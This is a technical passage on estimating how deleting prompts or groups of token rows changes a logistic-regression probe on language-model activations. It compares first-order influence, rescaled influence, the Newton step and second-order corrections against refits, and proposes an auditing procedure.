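Rubinstein and Hopkins proved that rescaled influence stays close to the Newton step when the interaction between any two different rows is small, a condition they call cross-sample incoherence. For a logistic regression, the main quantity in this condition, $\delta$, is the largest absolute value of the overlap between any two rows of the dataset. A second quantity, $\varepsilon$, multiplies each overlap by the size of one row's entry in $r$.

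They expect both to be small because two unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular. For linear regression with independent Gaussian rows, they estimate that $\delta$ is around $\sqrt d/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $n = 20{,}000$ rows and $d = 600$ effective coefficients, this would be about 0.001.

Tokens from the same prompt share much of their context, so their vectors are related. In the worked example with $\rho=0.9$, the overlap is 0.027, more than 20 times its value for independent rows.

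The theorem also limits the size of the deletion to

$$k\le\frac{1}{2\delta C_R},\qquad C_R=\frac{1}{1-h_{\max}}$$

where $h_{\max}$ is the largest leverage. With $\delta=0.027$ and a leverage of 0.03, the limit is 17 rows, so the theorem does not apply to a prompt of 20. At $\rho=0.5$ the limit rises to 32 rows and the theorem does apply, but the error it allows is slightly larger than the whole estimate if a test activation overlaps equally with all 20 tokens. A guarantee that loose has no practical value.

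The later paper by Rubinstein and Hopkins shows that rescaled influence is almost as accurate as the Newton step even for the worst possible choice of $k$ rows, but it assumes that the rows are independent and Gaussian. Such a dataset does not contain 20 near-copies of the same activation, so the result does not close this gap.

The same paper describes a weaker form of the problem that occurs even when rows are independent. Deleting a random group of $k$ rows removes about $k/n$ of the data's curvature in every direction. Rescaled influence doesn't account for this loss because it comes from many tiny overlaps between rows. Multiplying the estimate by $n/(n-k)$ corrects for it. The factor is 1.001 for one prompt out of 1,000, which is negligible, and 1.15 for a sentence frame with 88 of 680 rows. The second factor is too small if rows from the same frame overlap more than random rows do.

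### Computing the Newton step for every group

The formula requires factorising $H$ once for the whole dataset, then solving one small linear system for each group. A Cholesky factorisation, $H = LL^\top$ with $L$ lower-triangular, works well here.

1. Fit the probe until the slope of the loss is very close to zero. All three formulas assume that the original coefficients are at the minimum.
2. Form $H$ and factorise it.
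3. For each group, solve $LV=U^\top$ for $V$, then calculate $A=V^\top V$.
4. Solve $(I-A)z=r$ for $z$. The Newton step is the solution $\Delta$ of $L^\top\Delta=-Vz$.
5. Store the largest eigenvalue of $A$ with the result.

With 4,096 coefficients and 20,000 rows, forming $H$ takes about 340 billion operations and factorising it about 23 billion. Step 3 takes another 340 billion over all 1,000 prompts. The system in step 4 has only 20 equations and takes almost no computation to solve. An ordinary computer can finish the whole calculation in seconds or minutes. Factorising the remaining Hessian separately for each prompt would take about 23 trillion operations, nearly 70 times as many as step 3.

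To find the change in a probability, a loss or an AUC, it is best to add $\Delta$ to the coefficients and recalculate the quantity. Koh and colleagues point out that first-order influence often linearizes the quantity as well, which adds an error separate from any error in the coefficients.

Several details of the fit affect the formulas:

- **Row weights.** If the loss gives row $i$ a weight $c_i$, as Obeso and colleagues did for entity tokens, multiply both $w_i$ and $e_i$ by $c_i$.
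- **Averaged losses.** A program that averages the loss over rows weakens the total penalty when rows disappear. To keep it constant in a refit, multiply the penalty setting by $n/(n-m)$.
- **Very confident rows.** Dividing by $\sqrt{w_i}$ becomes unstable when $p_i$ is almost exactly 0 or 1. The equivalent form $-H^{-1}X_g^\top(I-W_gX_gH^{-1}X_g^\top)^{-1}e_g$ avoids the division.
- **Preprocessing.** If the same rows determined the scaling of the activations, the selection of features or the value of $\lambda$, a full refit would change those too. The formulas hold them fixed.

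The small system becomes large when a group has thousands of rows. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that even storing the group leverage matrix can be difficult for large clusters. A template that supplies 50,000 token rows would need a matrix of about 20 gigabytes, compared with 134 megabytes for $H$. Once a group has more rows than the probe has coefficients, subtracting $U^\top U$ from $H$ and factorising the result directly takes less computation. A dataset usually has few groups of that size, so refitting the probe without each one in turn is often feasible too, and it leaves no approximation error.

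## How far first-order influence falls short in experiments

To measure the error of an influence estimate, researchers delete a group from the training data, refit the model and compare the actual change with the estimate. Most of these experiments use logistic regression because it is quick to refit. First-order influence fairly consistently ranks groups in roughly the right order but underestimates their effects. Both findings have exceptions, and probes trained on many tokens per prompt have several of the properties that cause them.

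### Constructed groups in five datasets

Later work builds on an experiment by Koh and colleagues, who designed it to make first-order influence as inaccurate as possible. They fitted logistic regressions with an L2 penalty to five datasets: hospital readmissions (Diabetes), spam emails (Enron), photographs of dogs and fish (Dogfish), handwritten digits (MNIST), and sentences about chemicals and diseases (CDR). The datasets had between 1,800 and 55,000 rows. Dogfish (2,048 features, 1,800 rows) and Enron (3,289 features, 4,137 rows) had about as many features as rows, which is common for probes.

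For each dataset they built 1,700 groups (slightly fewer for MNIST), which ranged from 0.25% to 25% of the rows. Some groups contained rows with similar features or similar gradients, and others were random. Most contained rows that all had a large positive or all had a large negative influence on the loss of one test row. After refitting the model without each group, they recorded the change in three quantities:

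- the score of a test row, $\theta^\top x$
- the loss on a test row
- the self-loss, which is the total loss on the deleted rows themselves.

The rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes was between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. However, the predicted sizes often had large errors, and most were too small. The Newton step came close to the actual effect in most settings, although its errors were larger on Diabetes. A stronger penalty brought the first-order ranking closer to the actual one.

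First-order influence predicts that the self-loss will increase by $r^\top Ar$, while the Newton step predicts an increase of at least $r^\top A(I-A)^{-1}r$, apart from third-order terms in the loss. A residual pattern with eigenvalue $a$ has weight $a$ in the first expression and $a/(1-a)$ in the second. The second weight is never smaller, so first-order influence understates the increase. This is not guaranteed for the score of a test row, because the patterns can contribute with opposite signs and partly cancel.

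Koh and colleagues also point out that first-order influence tends to overstate the effect of adding a group of rows, the opposite of its error for removals. So it would probably make 50 more prompts from a familiar template look more useful than they are.

### Labelling functions and crowdworkers

The same study includes two datasets with natural groups, which are closer to prompts and templates than the constructed ones.

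In CDR, the groups came from 28 labelling functions, rules that either label a sentence or abstain. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects on the test loss was 1. A function's influence increased with the number of sentences it labelled, but not with its accuracy.

Class balance explains at least part of this. Each function gives only positive or only negative labels, so deleting one that covers many sentences changes the proportion of positive rows in the training data. The refitted model then does better on one class and worse on the other.

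The same thing can happen when every prompt from a template has the same label. Deleting the template may then have a large effect only because it removes many rows with that label, even if the template's wording hardly matters. Deleting the same number of random rows with that label is a useful comparison. The AUC also helps because it doesn't change when a constant is added to every score.

The second dataset, MultiNLI, has 392,702 sentence pairs based on the work of 380 crowdworkers. Koh and colleagues treated each worker's examples as a group and found rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 between predicted and actual effects, depending on the genre of the test sentences. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict that worker's influence.

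The most prolific worker wrote about 35,000 examples, 9% of the data. These examples had a negative influence on the test loss, which by the paper's definition means that deleting them should lower the loss. According to the appendix, they did lower performance on many genres, although they helped on fiction. In the main text, however, Koh and colleagues write that performance became worse after they removed the examples. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts both the definition and the appendix.

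Most workers helped the model on some genres and harmed it on the others. A single test loss combines these effects, which can cancel out, so it is worth calculating the deletion effect for a probe separately on each kind of test data.

### Deletions that lower the test loss

Koh and colleagues found one consistent exception. First-order influence did not reliably understate the change in loss on a test row when deleting a group lowered that loss.

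This happens because the loss is curved. Suppose a test row has label 1 and a score of −2, which gives a loss of 2.13. A deletion moves the score up or down by 3, but first-order influence predicts a move of only 2.4. The usual calculation multiplies 2.4 by the slope of the loss at the original score, which gives a change of 2.11 in either direction. The loss actually rises by 2.88 if the score falls, and drops by only 1.81 if the score rises. The same error in the score therefore makes the calculation understate the change in the first case and overstate it in the second.

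One remedy is to calculate the loss directly from the predicted score. Another is to add a term for the curvature of the loss, as Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) propose in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*. For a quantity $f$ with Hessian $H_f$, their estimate is

$$\nabla f^\top\Delta_{\text{first}}+\tfrac12\,\Delta_{\text{first}}^\top H_f\,\Delta_{\text{first}}$$

For a logistic loss, the second term is never negative, so it increases predicted harm and reduces predicted benefit.

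| Change in the test loss | Score falls by 3 | Score rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | +2.88 | −1.81 |
| First-order influence on the loss | +2.11 | −2.11 |
| Loss recalculated from the predicted score | +2.29 | −1.61 |
| With the extra term of Heo and colleagues | +2.42 | −1.81 |

(The exact match in the last cell is a coincidence.)

The extra term can be split into contributions from pairs of rows. In logistic regression, two rows with similar activations contribute a positive amount if their labels match and a negative amount if they differ. Heo and colleagues tested the estimate on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regressions to a small image network. It matched the rankings from retraining substantially better than first-order influence did.

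They argue that these pairs explain why first-order influence understates the effect of similar examples. This can only be part of the explanation, because Koh and colleagues found that it also understates effects on the scores of test rows. A score is linear in the coefficients, so $H_f$ is zero and the extra term disappears. The error for scores is in the predicted coefficients, and correcting it requires the curvature of the training loss, as in the Newton step.

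### When the ranking is wrong

A rank correlation above 0.9 suggests that first-order influence can at least find the most influential groups, as long as the correction from first-order influence to the true effect is similar for every group.

Koh and colleagues built two synthetic datasets in which first-order influence does not reliably track the effect of deleting a group of points. The first is the set of 120 points described earlier, in which some estimates have the wrong sign. The second has only four distinct points, each repeated many times, on two perpendicular axes, and each deletion removes copies of one point. Here first-order influence gets every sign right and understates every effect, but the correction factor grows much faster along one axis than along the other. Plotted against the Newton step, the estimates fall on two separate lines, so a group with a smaller first-order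 influence can have a larger effect than a group with a greater one.

Prompts could differ in the same way. In the worked example with 20 tokens per prompt, the correction factor was 1.03 for tokens that did not overlap and 2.19 for tokens with $\rho=0.9$. A repetitive prompt with half the first-order influence of a varied one would still have the larger deletion effect, since $0.5\times2.19=1.10$, which is more than 1.03. First-order influence is therefore most likely to misrank prompts that differ in length, token variety or label mix.

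First-order influence can also be less accurate when rows in a group have opposing effects. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note that a group's total influence can be near zero because its rows have weak effects or because strong effects cancel out. To tell these cases apart, they calculate half the variance of each row's influence on the chosen quantity. In their experiments, which included a logistic regression on Dogfish, first-order influence tended to be less accurate for groups with a higher variance.

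The variance of the influences within a group is easy to calculate, but for tokens from one prompt it is a poor warning that first-order influence will be inaccurate. Twenty identical tokens with the same label have identical influences, so the variance is zero, yet first-order influence can understate their joint effect by more than half. Choi and colleagues used random groups, which rarely contain near-copies. They also compared the estimates with the minimum of a related objective instead of a plain refit. For a penalised logistic regression fitted to its minimum, that comparison is equivalent to a refit if the objective uses the same penalty as the original fit.

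### Second-order group influence

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, extended the influence calculation by one order. They reduce the weight of the group and raise the weight of all other rows so that the total stays the same. Let $\alpha=m/n$ be the share of rows in the group. For a probe without a penalty, their estimate of the deletion effect in the notation used here is

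$$\Delta_{\text{second}}=\frac{1-2\alpha}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,\Delta_{\text{first}}+\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,H^{-1}U^\top U\,\Delta_{\text{first}}$$

The first part is a rescaled sum over rows. The second depends on pairs of rows, because $U^\top U\,\Delta_{\text{first}}$ combines the curvature of each row with the gradients of all the others. The paper's theorem adds the two orders with the signs for increasing a group's weight. The version above is for deletion, and Basu and colleagues use it later in the paper to search for influential groups.

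For a small group, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the estimate is nearly $-H^{-1}U^\top(I+A)r$. These are the first two terms of the expansion of the Newton step. More generally, the formula multiplies a residual pattern with eigenvalue $a$ by

$$\frac{1-2\alpha+a}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

and the Newton step multiplies it by $1/(1-a)$. The two factors are equal when $a=\alpha$, which means that the group's share of the curvature is the same as its share of the rows. They move apart as the group's share of the curvature grows beyond its share of the rows.

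| Deleted group | $\alpha$ | $a$ | Second-order ÷ first-order | Newton step ÷ first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half of a large dataset | 0.5 | about 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Prompt of 20 tokens, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.001 | 0.315 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| Prompt of 20 tokens, $\rho=0.9$ | 0.001 | 0.543 | 1.54 | 2.19 |
| Prompt of 20 identical tokens | 0.001 | 0.600 | 1.60 | 2.50 |

The formula therefore works best for large random groups, and at $\rho=0.9$ it closes slightly less than half the gap between first-order influence and the Newton step.

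Basu and colleagues compared first- and second-order influence estimates with refits of a logistic regression on MNIST, mostly for one misclassified test image. When they removed 50% of the training images, the second-order formula improved the correlation with the actual effects by over 55%. The gain was almost always above 40% for random groups of more than 36% of the images, but small for small random groups. When all the removed images showed the same digit, the gain was at least 15% at every group size.

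Group size probably helps explain why Koh and colleagues had reported rank correlations of at least 0.89 when there was still so much room for improvement. They pooled groups of very different sizes, and larger groups tend to have larger effects, which raises the correlation. They reduced this problem by including small groups with both high and low average influence, but Basu and colleagues avoided it by calculating a separate correlation for each size. Prompts in a probe dataset often have similar numbers of rows, so the correlation at a fixed size is more relevant.

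In one test on MNIST, the second-order formula took 28 seconds to calculate, compared with 17 for first-order influence. This modest increase makes it attractive for a model with millions of parameters. For a probe, the exact Newton step for a prompt requires solving only a small linear system, so there is little reason to use the second-order formula instead. Choi and colleagues propose an intermediate method that clusters the rows of a group and corrects the weight of each cluster. In a logistic regression, giving every row its own cluster produces the Newton step.

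### Logistic regression on frozen embeddings

The published experiments closest to a probe are Rubinstein and Hopkins's tests of rescaled influence. Most of their models are logistic regressions on frozen embeddings. Like the activations a probe uses, these embeddings are vectors from a pretrained network that receives no further training.

| Dataset | Source of the features | Rows $n$ | Features $d$ | $d/n$ |
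|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50, natural or artificial sounds | OpenL3 audio network | 1,600 | 512 | 0.32 |
| Cat vs Dog | ResNet-50 image network | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Truck vs Automobile | ResNet-50 image network | 9,600 | 2,048 | 0.21 |
| Dogfish | Inception v3 image network | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.14 |
| Enron spam | Word counts | 4,137 | 3,294 | 0.80 |
| IMDB film reviews | BERT language model | 40,000 | 512 | 0.01 |

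The experiments removed between 0.1% and 5% of the rows, or about 2 to 90 rows of Dogfish. Each removed group consisted of random rows, the nearest neighbours of a randomly chosen row, or rows with high first-order influence. IMDB was used only for a separate test of the ratio of features to rows.

On the other five datasets, first-order influence typically understated the effect, and rescaled influence was close to both the Newton step and the refit. ESC-50 was a partial exception because its rescaled estimates also had visible errors.

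Cat vs Dog is the clearest real example of first-order influence ranking groups incorrectly. The relationship between first-order influence and the actual effect depended on how Rubinstein and Hopkins chose the group, so when they plotted all the groups together, a larger predicted effect did not always mean a larger actual one. Rescaled influence remained accurate on the same groups. They attribute the wrong ranking to differences in the correction factor $1/(1-h_i)$ between rows. If all rows have similar leverage, first-order influence is too small by about the same factor for every group, which preserves the ranking, but the ranking becomes wrong if one way of choosing groups selects rows with high leverage.

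They also varied two properties that anyone fitting a probe can check:

- **Features per row.** With all or most of the IMDB reviews, first-order and rescaled influence nearly agreed. As the number of reviews fell, first-order influence became much less accurate. Rescaled influence held up far better, with some errors in the smallest samples.
- **Penalty.** On Dogfish, first-order influence was accurate only with a strong penalty, as the formulas predict.

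Many probes are on the unfavourable side of both comparisons. Hai and Li's probe on GPT-2 Small has 768 coefficients for 680 marked sentences, a ratio of 1.13, which is almost the same as Dogfish's. First-order influence would probably understate the effect of deleting the probe's sentence frames unless the penalty is strong.

A smaller experiment shows that the error can matter even for a single row. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the training data for Truck vs Automobile and estimated how much removing it would change its score. First-order influence underestimated the change, and rescaled influence was much closer.

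The good results for rescaled influence are harder to apply to tokens. In these datasets, the network computes each row from a separate image, sound clip, email or review. Tokens in one prompt share most of their context, and rescaled influence ignores the resulting overlap.

### Error rates for independent rows

The experiments did not explain why the Newton step is so much more accurate than first-order influence, and the guarantees available at the time were too loose to explain it. With the penalty set at the theoretically recommended strength for good predictions, the older bound on the Newton step's error scales as $k^2n/d^2$ for a deletion of $k$ rows. This bound grows with the dataset size, although the actual error shrinks.

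In December 2025, Rubinstein and Hopkins derived the rates quoted earlier for independent Gaussian rows. These rates match the actual error up to logarithmic factors. The table covers the worst possible group of $k$ rows as well as the average over random groups.

| Distance between coefficients | Average over random groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Newton step and refit | $kd/n^2$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$ |
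| First-order influence and Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$ |

When the number of coefficients $d$ is much larger than the number of deleted rows $k$, the Newton step keeps its advantage of roughly $\sqrt{d/k}$ even for the worst group. For that group, the advantage disappears once $k$ exceeds $d$, because $k^2$ then dominates both rates. Rubinstein and Hopkins presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 as an answer to the questions Koh and colleagues had left open.

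Rubinstein and Hopkins's proof is convincing for independent rows, but few probes have enough rows to satisfy its conditions. It requires $k$ and $d$ to be far below $\sqrt n$, so a probe with 768 coefficients would need far more than 590,000 rows, and one with 4,096 coefficients far more than 16.8 million. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect similar upper bounds to hold for larger $k$ and $d$, but they have not proved this.

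More rows would not solve the problem for tokens of one prompt, because the rates also depend on independence. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. For a random group of independent rows, the change in the coefficients scales as $\sqrt{kd}/n$. Dividing the average gap between first-order influence and the Newton step by this change gives

$$\frac{k+d}{n}$$

For 20 of 20,000 rows and 600 effective coefficients, the formula gives a gap of about 3% of the effect. This agrees with the worked example at $\rho=0$, where the Newton step is 1.03 times first-order influence. At $\rho=0.9$, with the same numbers of rows and coefficients, the Newton step is 2.19 times first-order influence, a gap of 119%. The formula still gives 3% because it has no term for overlap.

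The worst-case column does not help either, because a dataset of independent rows contains no set of 20 near-copies to choose. The rates also describe only the size of the error, not its direction, which Rubinstein and Hopkins name as a limitation of their analysis. Even a small error in the coefficients can change the sign of a small predicted effect on one test row.

### No published test on prompts

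No published study seems to compare first-order influence, the Newton step and actual refits for language-model probes with rows grouped by prompt. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none. The IMDB experiment, which predicts a label from BERT embeddings, comes closest, but each review is one row and the reviews are not grouped by a shared source.

The existing experiments still suggest that such a study would find that first-order influence understates most deletion effects, and that the Newton step is much more accurate as long as the deletion leaves enough rows of both classes. The understatement should be largest for long prompts whose tokens all have the same label, especially if the penalty is weak. It is harder to predict how often the ranking of prompts would be wrong, because that depends on how much the correction factors vary within one dataset, and nobody has published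 their distribution for a real probe.

Probes that average each prompt into a single row are closer to the published experiments. The remaining groups are then templates or topics, whose rows are separate but similar texts, much like the groups of similar images in Dogfish. The results of Koh and colleagues and of Rubinstein and Hopkins should apply fairly well to these groups, except for contrastive pairs, where rescaled influence is more likely to overstate the effect.

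## Finding influential prompts

To find the prompts whose removal would change the probe most, an auditor ranks them with the Newton step and checks the result with exact refits. The auditor doesn't rank by first-order influence because it would place many long, repetitive prompts too low.

1. Choose the outcome to watch before looking at any ranking.
2. Calculate each prompt's total leverage, largest eigenvalue and Newton-step effect on that outcome.
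3. Rank the prompts by the absolute size of the Newton-step effect.
4. Refit the probe without each of the top prompts in turn, and without each prompt in a random sample.
5. Read the flagged prompts, correct any errors and run the ranking again.

### Choosing an outcome

The same deletion can change one result a lot and another very little. *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue* describes a regression on 70 patients, one of whom had far more leverage than the rest. Dropping this patient raised the difference in slopes from 0.290 to 0.477 but moved the intercept by only 0.7 standard errors. This is part of the reason the paper's claim is based on the intercept.

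For a probe, the right outcome depends on what people will use it for.

| Outcome | Suitable when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the old and new coefficient vectors | Researchers interpret the probe's direction | A change in the intercept |
| Scores $\theta^\top x$ on held-out rows | The probe has to behave consistently on particular texts | Whether it makes more mistakes |
| AUC on held-out rows | The probe ranks texts for review | A shift of all scores by the same amount |
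| Loss on held-out rows | Users rely on the predicted probabilities | Gains on some kinds of text that offset losses on others |

A monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score needs a further outcome, the rate of false alarms at that score.

The angle can also be misleading by itself. In a space of several thousand dimensions, the coefficient vector can rotate by a large angle in directions where the activations hardly vary, with little change in the scores. Reporting the angle together with the change in held-out scores is safer.

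### How much leverage is high

In a linear regression with $k$ coefficients and $G$ clusters, the clusters' total leverages add up to $k$, so their average is $k/G$. MacKinnon and colleagues suggest that a cluster's leverage is probably not high at twice the average but probably is at five times the average. They call the exact cut-off a matter of judgement.

A penalised probe needs a different average, because the penalty absorbs part of the leverage. Over all prompts, the total leverages add up to the effective degrees of freedom,

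$$d_{\text{eff}}=\operatorname{tr}\big(H^{-1}X^\top WX\big)=\sum_j\frac{s_j}{s_j+\lambda}$$

where the $s_j$ are the eigenvalues of $X^\top WX$. (The second form assumes that the penalty also covers the intercept.) The average prompt then has a total leverage of $d_{\text{eff}}/G$.

In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts of 20 tokens, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 600, so the average total leverage per prompt is 0.6. A prompt with a total leverage of 1.2 is probably unremarkable, and one with 3.0 probably has high leverage. If the probe had 4,096 coefficients and someone used that number instead of 600, the upper threshold would rise from 3.0 to 20.5. No prompt could reach it, because each of its 20 rows has a leverage below 1.

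Long prompts can exceed the threshold just because they are long. Plotting each prompt's total leverage against its number of rows separates them from short prompts with unusual activations. MacKinnon and colleagues likewise consider a cluster's leverage more informative when its share of the total differs greatly from its share of the rows.

No comparable rule of thumb seems to exist for the largest eigenvalue $a$ of the group leverage matrix, but one can be based on the correction factor $1/(1-a)$, which is 2 at $a = 0.5$ and 5 at $a = 0.8$. It is reasonable to refit the probe without each prompt whose largest eigenvalue exceeds 0.5, whatever its rank.

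### Cook's distance for a whole prompt

Sometimes a probe has no single most important outcome. Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced for single rows of a linear regression in 1977, summarises the change in the whole fit. SAS's *The GENMOD Procedure* gives the version for clusters under the name DCLS. In the notation used here, with the effective degrees of freedom in place of the number of coefficients, it is

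$$D_g=\frac{\Delta_{\text{Newton}}^\top H\,\Delta_{\text{Newton}}}{d_{\text{eff}}}=\frac{r^\top(I-A)^{-1}A(I-A)^{-1}r}{d_{\text{eff}}}$$

The numerator is roughly twice the increase in penalised loss, over all the original rows, from replacing the original coefficients with the refitted ones. A residual pattern with eigenvalue $a$ has weight $a/(1-a)^2$, so the distance grows very quickly as $a$ approaches 1.

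A logistic regression on Icelandic chicken farms shows how quickly the weight grows with leverage. In *House-level risk factors associated with the colonization of broiler flocks with Campylobacter*, 212 flocks formed a group of identical copies, with the same values for every risk factor in the model. Together they had a leverage of 0.87, which gives a weight of about 51. The model predicted that 39% of these flocks would carry the bacterium, and 42% did. With that weight, the small gap was enough to produce a distance of 58.1 before division by the number of coefficients. The paper judged this to be of no great concern because the group was also the largest. The group's size does explain its leverage, but the other flocks supplied only 13% of the curvature in that direction, so they would have constrained the fitted value only weakly.

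Zhu, Ibrahim and Cho (2012), in *Perturbation and scaled Cook's distance*, point out that a large distance may mean only that the deleted set had many observations. They measure how much a deletion disturbs the model and use this measure to build scaled distances that can be compared more fairly. In a linear regression where only the coefficients are of interest, the measure is about half the total leverage of the deleted observations.

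A simpler scaling divides $D_g$ by its expected value if the model is correct. For an unpenalised linear regression with independent errors, that value is $\sum_j a_j/(1-a_j)$ divided by the number of coefficients, where the $a_j$ are the eigenvalues of $A$. For a prompt of 20 tokens with leverages of 0.03, the sum is 0.62 if the tokens do not overlap and 1.25 if $\rho=0.9$, so the repetitive prompt would have twice the distance on average even with ordinary residuals. Tokens that all carry their prompt's label do not have independent errors, so the scaled distances are useful for comparing prompts with one another but not with a fixed limit.

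### Deleting a prompt and deleting one of its tokens

According to SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, Pregibon illustrated the single-row diagnostics with 39 tests of how breathing rate and volume affect blood vessels in the skin of the fingers. Preisser and Qaqish's version for clusters can delete either a whole cluster or a single observation within one.

Their method assumes that rows within a cluster are correlated. This matters when deleting a single row, because the remaining rows still carry information about it. The formula therefore uses only the parts of the deleted row's features and residual that the other rows in the cluster do not predict. An ordinary probe assumes no correlation, so the formula reduces to the Newton step for a single row.

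In an audit, deleting a whole prompt shows how much the probe depends on it, while deleting a single token shows whether that token stands out from the rest of its prompt. After the audit flags a prompt, deleting its tokens one at a time can help to locate a wrong label. A prompt can have a large influence even if each of its tokens has a small effect, as the example of identical copies showed. If an annotator labelled whole spans, it is better to delete spans than tokens when searching within a flagged prompt.

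Preisser, Qaqish and Perin (2008), in *A note on deletion diagnostics for estimating equations*, later made the cluster calculation much faster with the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula, the general form of the identity that reduces the Newton step to a small linear system. The R package glmtoolbox also offers both deletions (R Documentation, *Dfbeta for Generalized Estimating Equations*).

### Two prompts whose ranking reverses

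Suppose prompts A and B each have 20 tokens, and every token has a leverage of 0.04. A's tokens are varied, while B's are repetitive. In both prompts, the residuals lie along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, $a$, so the Newton step is the first-order effect divided by $1-a$.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| First-order effect on the outcome | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Rescaled influence | 0.42 | 0.26 |
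| Total leverage | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Newton-step effect | 0.42 | 0.63 |

First-order influence and rescaled influence both rank A well above B, and the two have equal total leverage. Only the Newton step shows that B matters more, and B would rank above A at any eigenvalue above about 0.41.

The audit ranks prompts by the Newton-step effect and uses the eigenvalue only as a warning, because A would still rank ahead of B if B's residuals cancelled along the top eigenvector.

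A high correlation between estimated and actual effects does little to rule out such reversals. Hu and colleagues point out that first-order estimates can still be misleading for extreme rows.

### Checking the ranking with refits

The Newton step is least reliable for the prompts at the top of the list. Breheny, in lecture slides on regression diagnostics, describes one-step approximations as usually good but possibly far off for a point with very large influence. Ranking by estimated effect also tends to put overestimates at the top. Refitting the probe without each of the top 20 or 30 prompts in turn gives their exact effects. Starting each refit from the coefficients that the Newton step predicts usually saves most of the iterations.

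These refits cannot reveal prompts that the ranking placed too low, but checking a random sample can find some of them. If the estimate were badly wrong for 10% of prompts, a random sample of 30 would include none of those prompts about 4% of the time. Thirty good matches therefore make widespread errors unlikely, but a few dozen bad estimates among 1,000 prompts could easily go undetected. Errors are most likely for the longest prompts and those with the largest eigenvalues, so adding these to the sample makes the check more likely to find errors.

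Plotting the refitted effects against the estimates, as Rubinstein and Hopkins did, shows the size and direction of the errors. If all 1,000 refits are feasible, they give the exact ranking, so no sample is needed.

### When the audit misleads

Near-duplicate prompts can mask each other's influence, even when the probe is refit exactly without each prompt in turn. Suppose the dataset gains a second copy of prompt B. If the weights stay the same, the largest eigenvalue of each copy falls from 0.60 to 0.375. Deleting one copy now changes the outcome by only 0.16, because the other still constrains the fit, and both copies rank below prompt A. Deleting both copies changes the outcome by 0.78.

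Statisticians call this masking. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) proved an extreme version for linear regression in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*. As two nearly identical points move away from the rest of the data, the sum of their separate effects approaches zero, while their joint effect approaches a fixed, generally nonzero value.

The sign to look for is a prompt that has a substantial eigenvalue but a modest effect and resembles another prompt. For prompts $g$ and $h$, the matrix $U_gH^{-1}U_h^\top$ contains the overlaps between their rows. Its largest singular value is 0.375 for the two copies of B and close to zero for unrelated prompts. Searching for similar texts takes less computation and can be done first. Near-duplicates should then form one group. For the two copies of B, this group has a largest eigenvalue of 0.75.

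An eigenvalue close to 1 causes a different problem. Huang and colleagues added a single point at $x=y=10^6$ to 1,000 ordinary points with a downward trend. The slope was nearly 1 with the outlier and nearly −1 without it. First-order influence selected one of the ordinary points because the fitted line passed so close to the outlier that its residual was tiny. The Newton step corrects this exactly in a linear regression. In a probe, a slightly incomplete fit can change the estimate a lot, because the correction factor is 50 at an eigenvalue of 0.98 and 100 at 0.99. After the deletion, the penalty is almost the only thing that determines the coefficients in the corresponding direction. If estimates jump when $\lambda$ or the solver's tolerance changes, that is a sign of this problem, and only a refit gives a usable answer.

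Almost perfectly separated data are common when a probe has more coefficients than rows. Nearly every fitted probability is then close to 0 or 1, so the row weights are tiny and can change by a large factor after a deletion. For example, suppose a probe with one coefficient, no intercept and a penalty of $\lambda=0.01$ is fitted to 100 rows whose activations of 1 or −1 match their labels perfectly. Deleting half the rows changes the coefficient by −0.61, while first-order influence predicts −0.44 and the Newton step predicts −0.78. The Newton step is too large because the remaining rows gain weight as the coefficient shrinks. If most fitted probabilities are below 0.01 or above 0.99, that is a reason to distrust every estimate in the ranking and to do more refits.

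Finally, deleting a prompt may change the probe without changing the chosen outcome. The AUC can stay at 1.000 while the gap between the classes narrows. With 50 held-out texts in each class, it changes only when the two texts in one of the 2,500 cross-class pairs swap order. The held-out set may also contain nothing like the deleted prompt. Typical signs of these problems are a large Cook's distance and an unchanged outcome. The change in the probe may be harmless, but testing on a few held-out texts similar to the prompt would show whether it is.

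### Prompts that matter only together

Merging duplicates does not find every set of prompts with a large joint effect. Among 1,000 prompts there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, so testing every set soon becomes impossible as the sets get larger.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, proposed a fast way to check whether a conclusion in economics, such as the sign of an effect, depends on a small part of the data. They calculate the first-order influence of every observation on the conclusion and select those with the largest influence in one direction, up to a chosen share of the data. Refitting without these observations shows exactly how much the result changes, which gives a lower bound on the largest change that removing up to that share could cause. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, one observation out of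 16,500 determined the sign of the average effect on profit. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies the same idea to the logistic regression that turns users' votes between chatbots into a leaderboard.

To find influential prompts, one would add up the token influences within each prompt and select whole prompts. But the shortcut has the weaknesses of first-order influence, including masking. Huang and colleagues tested it on 1,000 points with a downward trend and ten distant points that reversed the overall slope. It selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and removing them did not restore the downward slope. Adding up the exact effects of deleting each point alone failed in the same way.

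A greedy search found exactly the ten distant points. It removes the most influential point, refits, recalculates the effect of each remaining point, and repeats. Each removal reveals the influence of any points that the removed point was masking. Of the methods that Huang and colleagues compared, only the greedy search with exact single-point effects passed all their tests.

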